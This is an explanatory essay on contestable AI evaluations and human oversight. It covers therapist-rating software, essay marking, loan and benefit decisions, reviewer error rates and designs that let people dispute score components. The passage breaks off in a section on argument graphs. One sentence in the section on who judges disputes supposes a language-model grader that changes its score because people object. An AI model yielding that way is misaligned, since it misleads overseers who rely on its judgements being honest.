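# Contestable Explanations and Human Oversight of AI Systems That Evaluate People, Work and Cases

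## What it means to contest an AI evaluation

Evaluative AI is software that scores, ranks or judges a person, a piece of work or a case. Schools use it to mark essays, welfare agencies to check benefit claims, and online platforms to decide which accounts to suspend. A professional is often still responsible for the decision, and the common safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the system's output, or can change it, before or after it takes effect. Researchers in design, computer science and law have argued that this safeguard works better when people can see the separate parts of an evaluation and dispute each one. They call a system that allows this "contestable".

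Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), in *Designing contestability*, proposed the principle for CORE-MI (Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing), a tool that automatically rates psychotherapists. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method, common in addiction treatment, in which the counsellor helps clients work through their mixed feelings about change without telling them what to do. Without such a tool, trained raters judge how well a counsellor practises it by listening to recordings and coding each of the counsellor's statements. Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021) estimate that a proficient coder, after about three months of training, needs up to two hours to code a 20-minute session, so nobody rates the vast majority of sessions.

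### From the score down to the recording

Two microphones in the clinic record the session. Software finds the speech, separates the two voices, transcribes the words, identifies which voice is the counsellor's, and divides the talk into utterances of roughly one thought each. A neural network gives every counsellor utterance one of nine labels, such as open question, closed question, simple reflection or complex reflection. For example, if a client says that the court sent him, "That's why you're here" is a simple reflection, and "This wasn't your choice to be here" is a complex one. A separate model scores the whole session from 1 to 5 on each of six qualities, including empathy and collaboration.

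The counsellor gets a report card. A coloured bar shows who spoke when, and moving the cursor over a turn brings up its words and label. The card also gives several ratios and an overall fidelity score out of 12. The score combines six measures: empathy, "MI spirit" (the mean of three of the session scores), reflections per question, the share of questions that are open, the share of reflections that are complex, and the share of utterances that fit the method. Each measure earns one point for meeting a basic benchmark or two for meeting an advanced one.

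A hypothetical counsellor scores 6 out of 12 and thinks this is too low. She asked 20 questions, and the software labelled 9 of them open. A standard scale for human raters sets basic proficiency at 50% open questions. If CORE-MI uses the same cut-off, her 45% earns no point. She looks along the bar and finds a question labelled "closed" that reads "Did you feel about going back?" She actually said "How did you feel about going back?" The software missed the word "How" and so mislabelled the question. Correcting the error would give her 10 open questions out of 20, enough to meet the cut-off and raise her score to at least 7.

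That kind of dispute is easy because the recording settles it. She could also accept the transcript but dispute a label. "Could you tell me about your family?" permits a yes or no, but no client answers it that way. Or she could accept every label and dispute the summary score, because a first session has to collect facts and the 50% rule makes no sense there. Finally, the client may have turned up drunk, and she kept to short closed questions because he could follow nothing else. Every word, label and ratio may then be right, but the score may still be wrong about her. She would need to add information that the microphones could not supply, rather than correct an entry on the report card.

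Flemotomos and colleagues' tests of CORE-MI, on sessions recorded at a university counselling centre between 2017 and 2020, give some idea of how often such disputes would have merit. The system's transcripts had word error rates of 32% in one test set and 38% in the other, although fillers such as "uh-huh" inflate those figures. Its labels were unreliable even when it worked from a perfect human transcript. On F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, it scored about 0.52 overall, around 0.8 for open questions and below 0.3 for simple reflections. In seven test sessions it mistook the client for the counsellor. Automatic checks withhold the report when a recording looks unusable, and about one recording in six failed them. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since, so these figures are out of date, but an evaluation can still go wrong in transcribing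 the words, identifying the speakers or labelling what they said.

Human raters also disagreed with each other. When two or three of them coded the same session, their agreement on collaboration was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A counsellor who disputes her collaboration score may therefore be asking for a different judgement, because there may be no agreed right answer.

Even if our counsellor corrected every label in the session, her empathy score would not change, because the software computes it from the words and short phrases that both speakers used, not from the labels. The system also confused simple and complex reflections, so its designers merged the two on the timeline, but the share of complex reflections still counts towards the 12 points. A counsellor who doubts that share cannot tell from the timeline which reflections counted as complex. She can attach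 a note to any utterance, but Flemotomos and colleagues describe the notes as comments for the counsellor and her supervisor, not as inputs to a new calculation.

A component is any part of an evaluation that a person can judge separately: an input fact, a sub-score, a reason, a weight or a rule. A contestable explanation shows the components and lets a person dispute them in a way that can change the result. The 2021 version of CORE-MI meets about half of this definition.

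### Why its designers wanted people to argue with it

The first worry was error. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the 2017 argument that models are fallible and will remain so, and that a wrong prediction can do great harm to both the person it concerns and the professional who answers for it. If people can intervene before the prediction takes effect, they can prevent some of that harm.

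A supervisor who found a trainee's session cold can name the moment she had in mind, listen to the trainee's account of it and change her view. When software takes over and the trainee gets a number on a report card, the trainee loses that conversation unless somebody builds a way to have it.

A manager can also use the number to decide whom to promote, and an insurer can use it to decide whom to pay. *Shaping Our Tools*, by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, cites the 2017 paper's warning that managers could use the system as a "blunt assessment tool", to the detriment of therapists and patients. Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018) later interviewed 21 counsellors for *It's hard to argue with a computer*, and four of them also feared misuse at work.

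Hirsch and colleagues drew three design recommendations from these worries. Developers should release the system in phases, first to expert users who can report its mistakes. They should make it legible, so that a user can trace a summary figure down to the predictions behind it. And they should give users a way to ask questions and record disagreements, partly so that harm to vulnerable users shows up in the aggregate.

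Four of the five people who wrote the 2017 paper (Hirsch, Narayanan, Imel and Atkins) had co-founded Lyssn.io by 2021, a company that makes tools for training, supervision and quality assurance in psychotherapy. Flemotomos and colleagues disclose this, along with the founders' equity. A company that sells such a tool benefits when therapists accept it, and a feature can make therapists more willing to accept a tool without making anyone better at catching its errors. This interest does not refute the paper's argument, which anyone can check on its merits. However, the paper only describes a design and argues for a principle, and is not evidence that the principle works.

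### Overriding, appealing, correcting, improving

The phrase "evaluative AI" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. The computer scientist Tim Miller used it to name a proposal for decision support in which the system sets out evidence for and against each option and need not recommend one. Such a system evaluates hypotheses to help a person decide, whereas CORE-MI evaluates a counsellor. "Hypothesis-driven support" is a clearer name for Miller's proposal, and it leaves "evaluative AI" for systems that score or judge people, their work or their cases.

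The decision-maker is the professional who uses the evaluation and is responsible for the decision, here the clinical supervisor. The evaluated person is anyone the evaluation is about or whose interests it affects. Here that is the counsellor and arguably also the client, who isn't scored but is counselled by someone trained to score well on the software. A counsellor who uses CORE-MI on her own to improve fills both roles.

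People in these roles can respond to a bad score in several ways that everyday speech lumps together as "challenging" it.

| Response | Who acts | What the person assumes | With CORE-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Decision-maker | The output is wrong, at least for this case | A supervisor passes a trainee despite a failing score |
| Appeal | Evaluated person | Someone should review the decision | The trainee asks the head of training to look at the failed assessment again |
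| Correction of data | Usually the evaluated person | An input fact is false | The counsellor restores the missing "how" |
| Recourse | Evaluated person, on advice | The decision is valid, and the next one could be better | The counsellor resolves to ask more open questions |

A supervisor who accepts a wrong score over-relies on the system, and one who rejects a right score under-relies on it. Since an override can be a mistake, a high override rate proves nothing until someone checks which scores were right. The reversal rate, the share of appeals that end with the decision changed, also proves little on its own because it covers only the people who appealed.

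Correcting data is narrower than either. Kluttz and colleagues point to American privacy laws that entitle people to see and correct the information an organisation used about them. A loan applicant can exercise this right in full by having the lender fix a wrong address in her file, even if the lender leaves its refusal in place.

Designers can easily pass off recourse as contestation, but a system can offer excellent recourse and still give people no way to contest its decisions. "Pay off your credit card and apply again in six months" is useful advice to someone the lender rightly refused. It is an insult to someone the lender confused with a namesake, because it assumes the lender assessed the right person, which is what she disputes.

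### Explaining a result and defending it

An explanation of how a result came about may not justify it, because a justification has to show why the result is acceptable. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan and explains that it took the applicant's age into account. Even if the explanation is true, it does not justify the refusal, since discrimination law may forbid the use of age. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to point to a policy that the law permits, such as requiring applicants to be adults or the loan to end before the borrower retires, and show that the policy covers this applicant.

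Explanation and justification overlap in practice. The same fact can serve as either, depending on the speaker's purpose, and "because" can introduce both. But they invite different replies. If a counsellor learns that she lost a point because 11 of her 20 questions were closed, she can check the count. If she also learns of the rule that half of a counsellor's questions should be open, she can ask who decided that, on what evidence, and whether it holds for a drunk client. A system that only explains her score lets her check the count but gives her no basis for questioning the rule.

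Dignum and colleagues sort objections by whether they target the input, the algorithm or the output. One of their examples falls somewhere between a dispute about facts and a dispute about rules. The institution has counted an applicant's children as dependants, and the applicant replies that they are adults. The two sides disagree about whether these children count as dependants, though both accept that the children exist and that dependants matter to the decision. The same sort of question arises with CORE-MI's labels.

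A person can also contest the system that produced her result. If CORE-MI's speech recogniser made more mistakes with one regional accent, a counsellor with that accent could correct the wrong words in her transcript but would have no way of knowing that forty colleagues were doing the same. Dignum and colleagues divide contestation into appeals, through which the people affected contest particular decisions, and audits, through which authorised third parties examine how the algorithm operates. Alfrink and colleagues add that existing appeal procedures mostly handle decisions one at a time, which suits the organisation better than a group with a common complaint. They suggest publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position.

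### Who contests, when, and before whom

Alfrink and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on contestable AI and identified five features of systems and six practices of developers. The features are built-in safeguards (such as a second automated system that sends a case to a human when it disagrees with the first), interactive control over decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. Of these, decision-makers mainly use interactive control, which lets them correct or override an output. People being evaluated can use explanations, requests for review and scrutiny tools, and in some systems the interactive controls too. Because many people lack the time and skill to appeal, it helps that third parties such as civil society groups can scrutinise the system and request a review on someone's behalf.

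The practices allow for disputes before a decision as well as after it. Alfrink and colleagues want people to be able to challenge an output while it is still a proposal, and to challenge the choice of data and goals while developers are still making it. They call this early stage agonistic, meaning that developers should expect the people affected to disagree with them and should give that disagreement a place in the process. For CORE-MI, this would have meant debating the 50% rule with counsellors before writing it into the software. The remaining practices are safeguards set in advance, quality checks during development and after release, training for users, and oversight by third parties. These are sensible proposals, but Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of the publications are not based on a tested intervention, and they did not validate the framework in that article either.

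The forum for a dispute matters as much as its timing. A person may take a dispute to the system itself (through a control that recalculates the score), to someone inside the organisation, or to an outside body such as a court or regulator. For the inside reviewer, Alfrink and colleagues take two conditions from the legal literature: the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and more information than the system supplied. In the case of the drunk client, a supervisor who has only the report card is a human in the loop, but she cannot tell that the score is unfair without hearing from the counsellor. Some scholars whom Alfrink and colleagues review go further and say that nobody has really contested a decision until the two sides have exchanged arguments about the particular case.

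Kluttz and colleagues write only about decision-makers, specifically doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use predictive software in their own field. Their main example is predictive coding, which lawyers use to sort documents during litigation. They want the professional to question the software while working with it, instead of leaving disagreement to an appeal or lawsuit after the damage is done. They also want her to see its inputs and assumptions, set thresholds herself instead of accepting the vendor's defaults, and make corrections that feed back into the system. They concede that this is a research agenda with no settled techniques yet, and that studies have found mixed results on whether explanations improve decisions.

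Their account fits a lawyer who uses a document tool every day much better than it fits a benefit claimant. The claimant did not choose the software, sees its result once, perhaps only in a letter, and cannot adjust its threshold. She needs notice that a decision exists, reasons she can answer, and a reviewer with the power to change the outcome.

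## Why disputing parts of an evaluation is said to improve oversight

The case for contestable explanations is an argument about correcting errors. Written out, it has five premises:

1. AI evaluations contain errors.
2. Some errors are visible only in a component, not in the overall result.
3. The decision-maker or the evaluated person knows things that the system does not.
4. Someone can check a disputed component against a recording, a document or a rule.
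5. Correcting a component changes the result, and the correction can also improve later evaluations.

On this view, people who can see and dispute the components of an evaluation will leave fewer wrong results uncorrected than people who see only the total.

Premise 1 is empirical, and CORE-MI's transcripts alone would establish it for that system. Premise 2 is partly arithmetic, because different sets of sub-scores can add up to the same total, but only data can show how many real errors go unnoticed as a result. Premise 3 is empirical, and whether it holds varies from case to case. A supervisor who sat in on the session knows a lot that the microphones missed, while a clerk reading the software's printout may know nothing beyond it. Whether premise 4 holds depends on the component. A recording settles whether the counsellor said "how", but there is no comparable evidence for checking a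 collaboration score on which trained raters barely agree.

The first half of premise 5 depends on whether developers choose to connect the component to the result. The second half is an empirical claim and is less certain. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that explanations should help developers fix the cause of a mistake, but admits that this may be "to some extent wishful thinking", because developers have few ways to change a model's behaviour other than retraining it on more or different data.

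Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people also look at the components and object to the wrong ones more often than to the right ones. That is also an empirical claim, and most of the argument's problems come from it.

### A fail at 3.4

Suppose software marks an exam essay from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, and the pass mark is a mean of 3.5. A student who gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 has a mean of 3.4, so she fails.

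The student got the 1 for how she handled opposing views. She described a position in one paragraph in order to refute it, but the software treated that position as her own, so she seemed to contradict herself. A teacher reads the paragraph and gives it a 3, which raises the mean to 3.8, and the student passes.

If the teacher sees only the 3.4, she has no reason to object. Another student with 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 also has a mean of 3.4, and there may be nothing wrong with that mark. To find the error, the teacher would have to mark the essay again from scratch, and a school that did this for every essay would save no time by using the software. The five scores show her where to look, because a 1 next to four 4s is odd. If the 1 also comes with a link to the paragraph it is based on, she can check it in a minute.

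An odd score may still be right, since some good writers do ignore the other side and deserve the 1. The breakdown also does little to reveal errors that don't stand out. If the second student deserved a 4 on everything, her three 3s would look ordinary and she would still fail. If the software had wrongly given a 4 where a 1 was fair, the student would have passed and had no reason to tell anyone.

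### Counting what a reviewer fixes and what she spoils

The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, likewise require that it reliably reduce the risks of using the system, whether from inaccurate or unfair outputs. They say the person overseeing the system must therefore detect errors reliably and intervene effectively after finding one.

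They describe the detection part using signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well people tell two kinds of case apart when the evidence is noisy. Here the two kinds are wrong and right evaluations. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong evaluations that the reviewer objects to, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of right evaluations that she objects to.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 evaluations are wrong, and that every objection changes the result. A reviewer who objects to 6 of the 10 wrong evaluations and 5% of the 90 right ones corrects 6 and makes 4.5 wrong on average, leaving 1.5 fewer wrong results. If she objects to 10% of the right ones instead, she makes 9 wrong, and the school ends up with 3 more wrong results than it would have without a reviewer. She corrects the same 6 errors in both cases, so a list of the errors she corrected would not show this difference.

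Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas for separating a reviewer's skill from her readiness to say yes:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.6) is about 0.25 and Z(0.05) is about −1.64. The first quantity, d', is sensitivity. It is zero for a reviewer who objects to right and wrong evaluations equally often, and grows as she gets better at telling them apart. The second, c, is the criterion. It is high if she wants a lot of evidence before objecting, and negative if she objects at the slightest doubt.

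| Reviewer | Wrong results fixed, of 10 | Right results spoiled, of 90 | d' | c | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to 5% of right results | 6 | 4.5 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Objects to 10% of right results | 6 | 9 | 1.53 | 0.51 | −3 |
| Same sensitivity as the row above, stricter criterion | 3 | 1.8 | 1.53 | 1.29 | 1.2 |

The bottom row shows the harmful reviewer after someone has persuaded her to object less. She is no better at spotting errors and catches half as many, but she now does more good than harm.

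A reviewer improves on the system only if H divided by F is greater than the number of right evaluations for each wrong one. In the example that ratio is 9 to 1, so a reviewer who catches 60% of errors has to keep her false alarm rate below about 6.7%. If the vendor improves the software until only 2 evaluations in 100 are wrong, the ratio becomes 49 to 1 and her limit drops to about 1.2%. Reviewers therefore find it harder to improve on a system as it gets more accurate. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a school that thinks it much worse to fail a good student than to pass a weak one should want its reviewers to question fails more readily than passes.

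The argument works only if a contestable explanation raises sensitivity. It could easily lower the criterion instead, because it gives people more things to object to. Suppose a reviewer wrongly disputes 1% of sound components, independently of one another, and each of these disputes makes the result wrong. With five components, she would turn 4.9% of correct evaluations into wrong ones. With seven, she would do so for 6.8%, which is over the limit. These numbers exaggerate the harm, because many real disputes would not change the result. Still, an organisation can tell whether its reviewers have improved only by testing them on cases whose correct answers it knows.

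### Miller's case against starting with a recommendation

The essay software gives the teacher a mark and then shows her the parts that make it up. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) argues this order is a mistake.

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never gives you an answer. Miller argues that most AI decision support works like Bluster, yet when he polled the audience at a talk, only three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster.

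Miller's main worry is that people fixate on one hypothesis, looking for evidence for it without considering the others. Recommendations encourage this, and the usual explanations don't help much because they justify the recommendation. A doctor who asks a diagnostic tool "why not B?" gets only the reasons against B. Miller thinks fixation is often behind both over-reliance and under-reliance, since a person can fixate on the machine's answer or on her own. He also objects that recommendations take away control, because users can't choose which options to get feedback on.

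The rest of Miller's case is about how experts think. The philosopher Charles Peirce used the term "abductive reasoning" for how people respond when something surprises them. They guess at possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, settle on the best for now, and revise it if something new turns up. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found a similar pattern in expert decision-makers, who use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then consider them one at a time. The good ones look for evidence against an option as well as for it. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then tried to disprove it, while those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

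Miller wants software to help people test their intuitions, whereas some researchers try to suppress intuition by forcing users into slow, deliberate thinking. A doctor using a diagnostic tool has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and why the tool produced its output. Ordinary explanations address the second problem, but Miller wants tools to address the first.

Miller's example is a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three likely diagnoses out of seven, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, it shows her that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. She can check the other candidates the same way before making the diagnosis herself. Miller contrasts this with "cognitive forcing", in which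 the tool withholds its recommendation for a while, for instance until the user has given her own answer. He argues that such a tool still recommends an answer, only later.

He says hypothesis-driven support suits medium- and high-stakes decisions for which a human is accountable, and which come up rarely enough that she has time to explore. When the stakes are low, time is short or there are a great many decisions to make, a recommendation may work better. He expects his approach to take more mental effort and to be less popular, despite what his audience told him. In an experiment he cites, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance slightly, and participants liked it least of the designs they tried. He also sees a "very real risk" that people who ignore recommendations and explanations will ignore evidence too, but he expects them to engage more with a process that they control and would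 follow naturally. He made that prediction in 2023, and he and others have since begun to test it.

These limits rule out many uses of evaluative AI. A teacher can't explore hypotheses about each of a school's three thousand essays, but a panel that hears thirty appeals a year could perhaps do so for each appeal. Miller also writes only about decision-makers, whereas a student who has already failed needs someone else to change the result.

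Miller's argument partly supports contestable components and partly undermines them. One feature he suggests lets the decision-maker change a piece of evidence and have the tool evaluate the case again, which is very close to disputing a component. But the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 are still five verdicts, and a teacher who sees them first may read the essay looking for whatever earned the 1. On his view, the software should instead show her the passages that count for and against a pass, and leave the marks to her.

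### What should make a decision-maker change the result

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, and the explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this explanation, absurd as it looks, establishes much less than a mistake in the model, though she may well think she has found one.

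A loan applicant can challenge a bank's decision by the bank's own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it approves an applicant if her probability of repaying, given features such as income and debt, is above a threshold it has chosen. Its decision depends on a model's estimate of that probability and on its record of her features, and either can be wrong. If she can show that the true probability for her true features falls on the other side of the threshold, the bank should reverse its decision under that rule.

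The explanation in the example comes from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour near a single case. If the applicant is right that a larger loan never makes repayment more likely, and LIME's fit is good enough, the model's probability estimate must be wrong somewhere near her case. But most models give some wrong estimates, and the rejection may still be right for her.

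Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar results for two other popular methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a very similar applicant whom the model would have approved. If both applicants deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but that may be the one it would have approved. Similar applicants don't always deserve the same decision, since a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can have identical finances but differ in their legal capacity to borrow. The third method, Anchors, finds a set of conditions that is nearly always enough to fix the model's decision in cases like hers. If those conditions clash with a sound view of what ought to be enough, the model is wrong about some similar case, though not necessarily about hers.

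This is a serious objection, because the standard reason for using such methods is to give people an explanation so that they can contest the decision. But Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing the decision.

A person can dispute a wrong entry in the record. If an applicant proves that her income is higher than the bank recorded, and the model approves her at the correct income, the bank can refuse her only by doubting its own model. To find the error and learn whether correcting it changes the result, she has to see her data and try other values in the model.

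A dispute can also bring in evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she can produce her drafts, notes and the file's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictions, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the school has no model for weighing a version history, so a person has to decide how much it counts, and the dispute can turn into a negotiation.

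They also count disagreement between equally good models as evidence. A developer can train many models by the same process, with about the same accuracy, that differ only in choices such as the random seed. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models reject the applicant and 30 approve her. Then 30% of the models are wrong about her if rejection is right, and 70% are wrong if approval is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This evidence seems weaker than the other two kinds because it shows that her result depended partly on luck, but not which result is correct. It looks more like a reason for human review than a reason to approve the loan.

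The objection doesn't apply to the misread essay, because the 1 is one of the numbers that the pass rule averages. The teacher can correct it like a wrong entry in the record, and the new result follows by arithmetic. The counsellor with the drunk client in the previous section has the other good kind of evidence, a fact that the system never took in. The objection does apply to components that only approximate the system's behaviour after the event, as LIME's weights do. A developer could also have a language model write five plausible sub-scores next to a total produced in some other way. The result would look exactly like the essay report, but disputing the sub-scores would not change the total.

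Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections aside. They also assume that both sides want the correct answer, which they acknowledge is untrue of many real disputes.

### Whether anyone checks

Premise 4 is that someone can check a component, but this helps only if someone does. In several experiments Miller reviews, most participants did not engage with the explanations. Those who did tended to think they had understood them and became over-confident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Miller cautions that these participants were not experts and had little to lose.

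Professionals don't always do better. Buijsman describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse, spent less time and clicked less than those with a 75% accurate one. People can also rely on a system too little. In another study he cites, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When its answer differed from theirs, they kept their own in 72% of cases. They got 53.9% correct, compared with 55.5% for people without help.

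Buijsman replies that the common explanation methods don't give people real understanding. People who see these explanations are no better at predicting what the system will do next, so we can't learn much from the experiments about what would happen if people did understand it. This reply is a bit convenient, since it would excuse almost any disappointing result. His better evidence comes from a few studies in which researchers designed the explanation for the particular task, to make the answer easier to check. In those studies, over-reliance fell and performance improved. This fits the essay example, where most of the benefit comes from the link to the paragraph, because it replaces an hour of marking with a minute of reading. Buijsman calls the evidence limited.

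He also recommends a way around the problem. At one health insurer, software screens the claims and automatically pays those that score high enough. The rest go to an employee who assesses them without seeing any AI output, so she can't accept a score without thinking, and she can explain any rejection in her own words. The insurer gets human judgement where a mistake would hurt the customer, without showing anyone the components of a score. Defenders of contestable explanations have to show that such explanations work better than this simpler arrangement.

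The evaluated person has different motives and knowledge from the reviewer. A student who has failed by a tenth of a mark will read the report closely, and she knows what her paragraph meant. She will probably also dispute a low mark that she deserved. In signal detection terms, she has a strong reason to set a low criterion for disputing marks, however well she can tell wrong marks from right ones. Her complaints are therefore useful only if someone with time and skill separates the valid ones from the rest.

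### Who takes the blame

Requiring people to catch an algorithm's errors can do harm if they are poor at it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look safe to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Kluttz and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zones". They absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argues that responsibility should lie with whoever actually has control.

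In the opinion piece *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls it a myth that a human in the loop preserves accountability. He writes that the human often appears only at the end, after other people's choices of objectives and constraints have shaped the output. The teacher is in this position. She can change the 1 to a 3, but she didn't choose the five criteria, their equal weights or the pass mark. If she has two hundred essays to approve by Friday and doesn't notice the misread paragraph, the school can truthfully say that a qualified teacher approved the fail.

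The best available reply is that disputes over components leave better evidence than a reviewer's signature. If teachers at thirty schools keep disputing the same criterion for the same reason, the fault is probably in the software, and the record of corrections shows where. A reviewer who can only approve or reject leaves no such record. Green's own remedy is to move the burden from the individual to the institution. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm. Records of disputes, checked against correct answers, could supply some of the evidence that oversight works.

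But the reply works only if somebody collects the disputes and somebody outside the organisation can see them. Otherwise, a contestable explanation could make Green's problem worse. For example, a school that shows each student five sub-scores, each with a button to dispute it, can tell a student who fails that she had five chances to object.

### Why the system should not judge disputes about itself

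*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) says that AI systems cannot and should not referee disputes over evaluations. An organisation with thousands of disputes to settle will still be tempted to let the software settle them.

Diakopoulos describes an idealised dispute in six steps. A person learns of a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is worth making, and then argues for a different result. The system may respond with a justification, an exchange that some developers build as an argument graph. Finally, someone decides who is right. The system is therefore one of the parties to the argument. Diakopoulos adds that power matters more than this sequence suggests, because the person in the idealised version can demand an answer. In real cases, operators deny responsibility, withhold information, blame their own staff or delay. Unlike software, courts,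 political bodies and the press can compel an answer, each in its own way.

Like Dignum and colleagues, Diakopoulos distinguishes disputes over the facts from disputes over the norms meant to justify a decision. The essay shows why neither kind should go back to the software. If the student disputes the 1 and the software processes the same paragraph again, a second 1 is weak evidence that the first was right, because whatever caused a misreading the first time would probably cause it again. A change to 3 might also be weak evidence if the software is a language model that tends to give in when people object. The problem is more basic for disputes over norms, because the software applies the rule that a mean below 3.5 is a fail, and applying a rule doesn't show whether it is a good one.

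Whoever settles a dispute needs the authority to change the result, as Alfrink and colleagues said of reviewers. Diakopoulos, drawing on work by Herman Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, says that person should also have access to the reasons behind the result. The software can still recalculate the mean once the teacher has changed the 1 to a 3. But the teacher decides whether the paragraph deserves the 3, and whoever sets the exam decides whether a low score on one criterion should be able to fail a student with four 4s.

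## How systems are built so that parts can be disputed

Changing the misread essay's 1 to a 3 lets the student pass only because the software computes the mark from the five scores. Developers have to build that link, and researchers who study explanation have mostly not asked them to. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) point out that a conventional explainable system need not correct anything when its explanation exposes a fault. They say a contestable system must also take in a person's grounds for objecting and have some method of redress that revises the decision or the model.

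Their example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and having taken no career breaks. The bank refuses a woman who once took parental leave. She can object to the refusal itself, whatever the reason for it. If she can see the rules, she can also object to the step that treated her leave as a gap in employment. A regulator who reads the same rules can object to the definition on behalf of every applicant, without waiting for a complaint. The bank could fix the rule by adding an exception for parental leave.

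Engineers have found several ways to connect the parts of an evaluation to its result. Their work shows what a person can change and how much that changes the result, but it can't show whether people will change the right things.

### Weighing one fact at a time

Weight of evidence is a statistical measure of how much a single fact should shift belief in a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use it to build the hypothesis-driven support that Miller proposed. For a hypothesis h and a fact x:

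woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

P(x | h) is the probability of seeing the fact if the hypothesis is true, and P(x | not h) is the probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the fact makes no difference.

Suppose a welfare agency's software checks whether a benefit claim contains an error and finds three relevant facts. The numbers in this example are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

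| Fact | Probability if the claim has an error | Probability if it has none | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared income differs from the tax record | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.79 |
| The claimant moved recently | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Ten years of claims without an error | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.92 |

The weights add up to 1.28. If one claim in ten has an error, the odds before anyone looks at the facts are 1 to 9, and their natural logarithm is −2.20. Adding 1.28 gives −0.92, which corresponds to a 29% probability of an error.

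Le and colleagues add a factor, gamma, for how much importance a person gives to each fact:

woe(h) = γ₁ × woe(h | x₁) + γ₂ × woe(h | x₂) + …

An official notices that the tax record is from last year, before the claimant lost her job. The official disregards the mismatch by setting its gamma to 0, which lowers the probability of an error to 6%. If the official half trusts the record and sets gamma to 0.5, the probability is 14%.

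A claimant who can prove the right figure should ask the agency to correct the entry, not just discount it, because a record that matches her declaration is evidence that her claim is sound. Suppose she produces this year's tax record and it matches the income she declared. If 40% of claims with errors and 90% of sound claims have matching records, the match has a weight of −0.81, and the probability of an error falls to 3%. If an official only ignores the wrong entry, the estimated probability stays a little higher than it should be.

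Le and colleagues use gamma to describe how an expert weighs evidence in her own judgement. In their example, a clinician ignores dense hair in an image of a skin lesion, however much weight the model gives it. To let people contest the weights, a developer would have to put gamma on the screen as a control that recalculates the total. Le and colleagues tested a version that showed people six facts about a house and the evidence for and against a low, medium and high price, but no recommendation. Lay participants judged prices more accurately with this version than when they were given a recommendation.

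The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on an assumption that is easy to miss. Le and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the facts as independent of one another once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the agency's software also compares the claimant's bank deposits with her declared income, and the deposits differ from it exactly when the tax record does. The deposits add no new information, but the software still adds another 1.79, and the probability of an error rises from 29% to 71%. An official who misses the overlap will see two strong signs of an error where there is only one, but an official who notices it can set one gamma to 0.

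She also can't check the 0.6 and the 0.1 by reading the claim. Those numbers come from past cases, so she would need the agency's data to dispute them.

### Arguments with scores

Many objections are reasons rather than numbers, and an argument graph is a way to calculate with them. Each argument in the graph has a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength on its own. Arguments can support or attack a conclusion or one another, and a fixed rule computes the conclusion's final strength.

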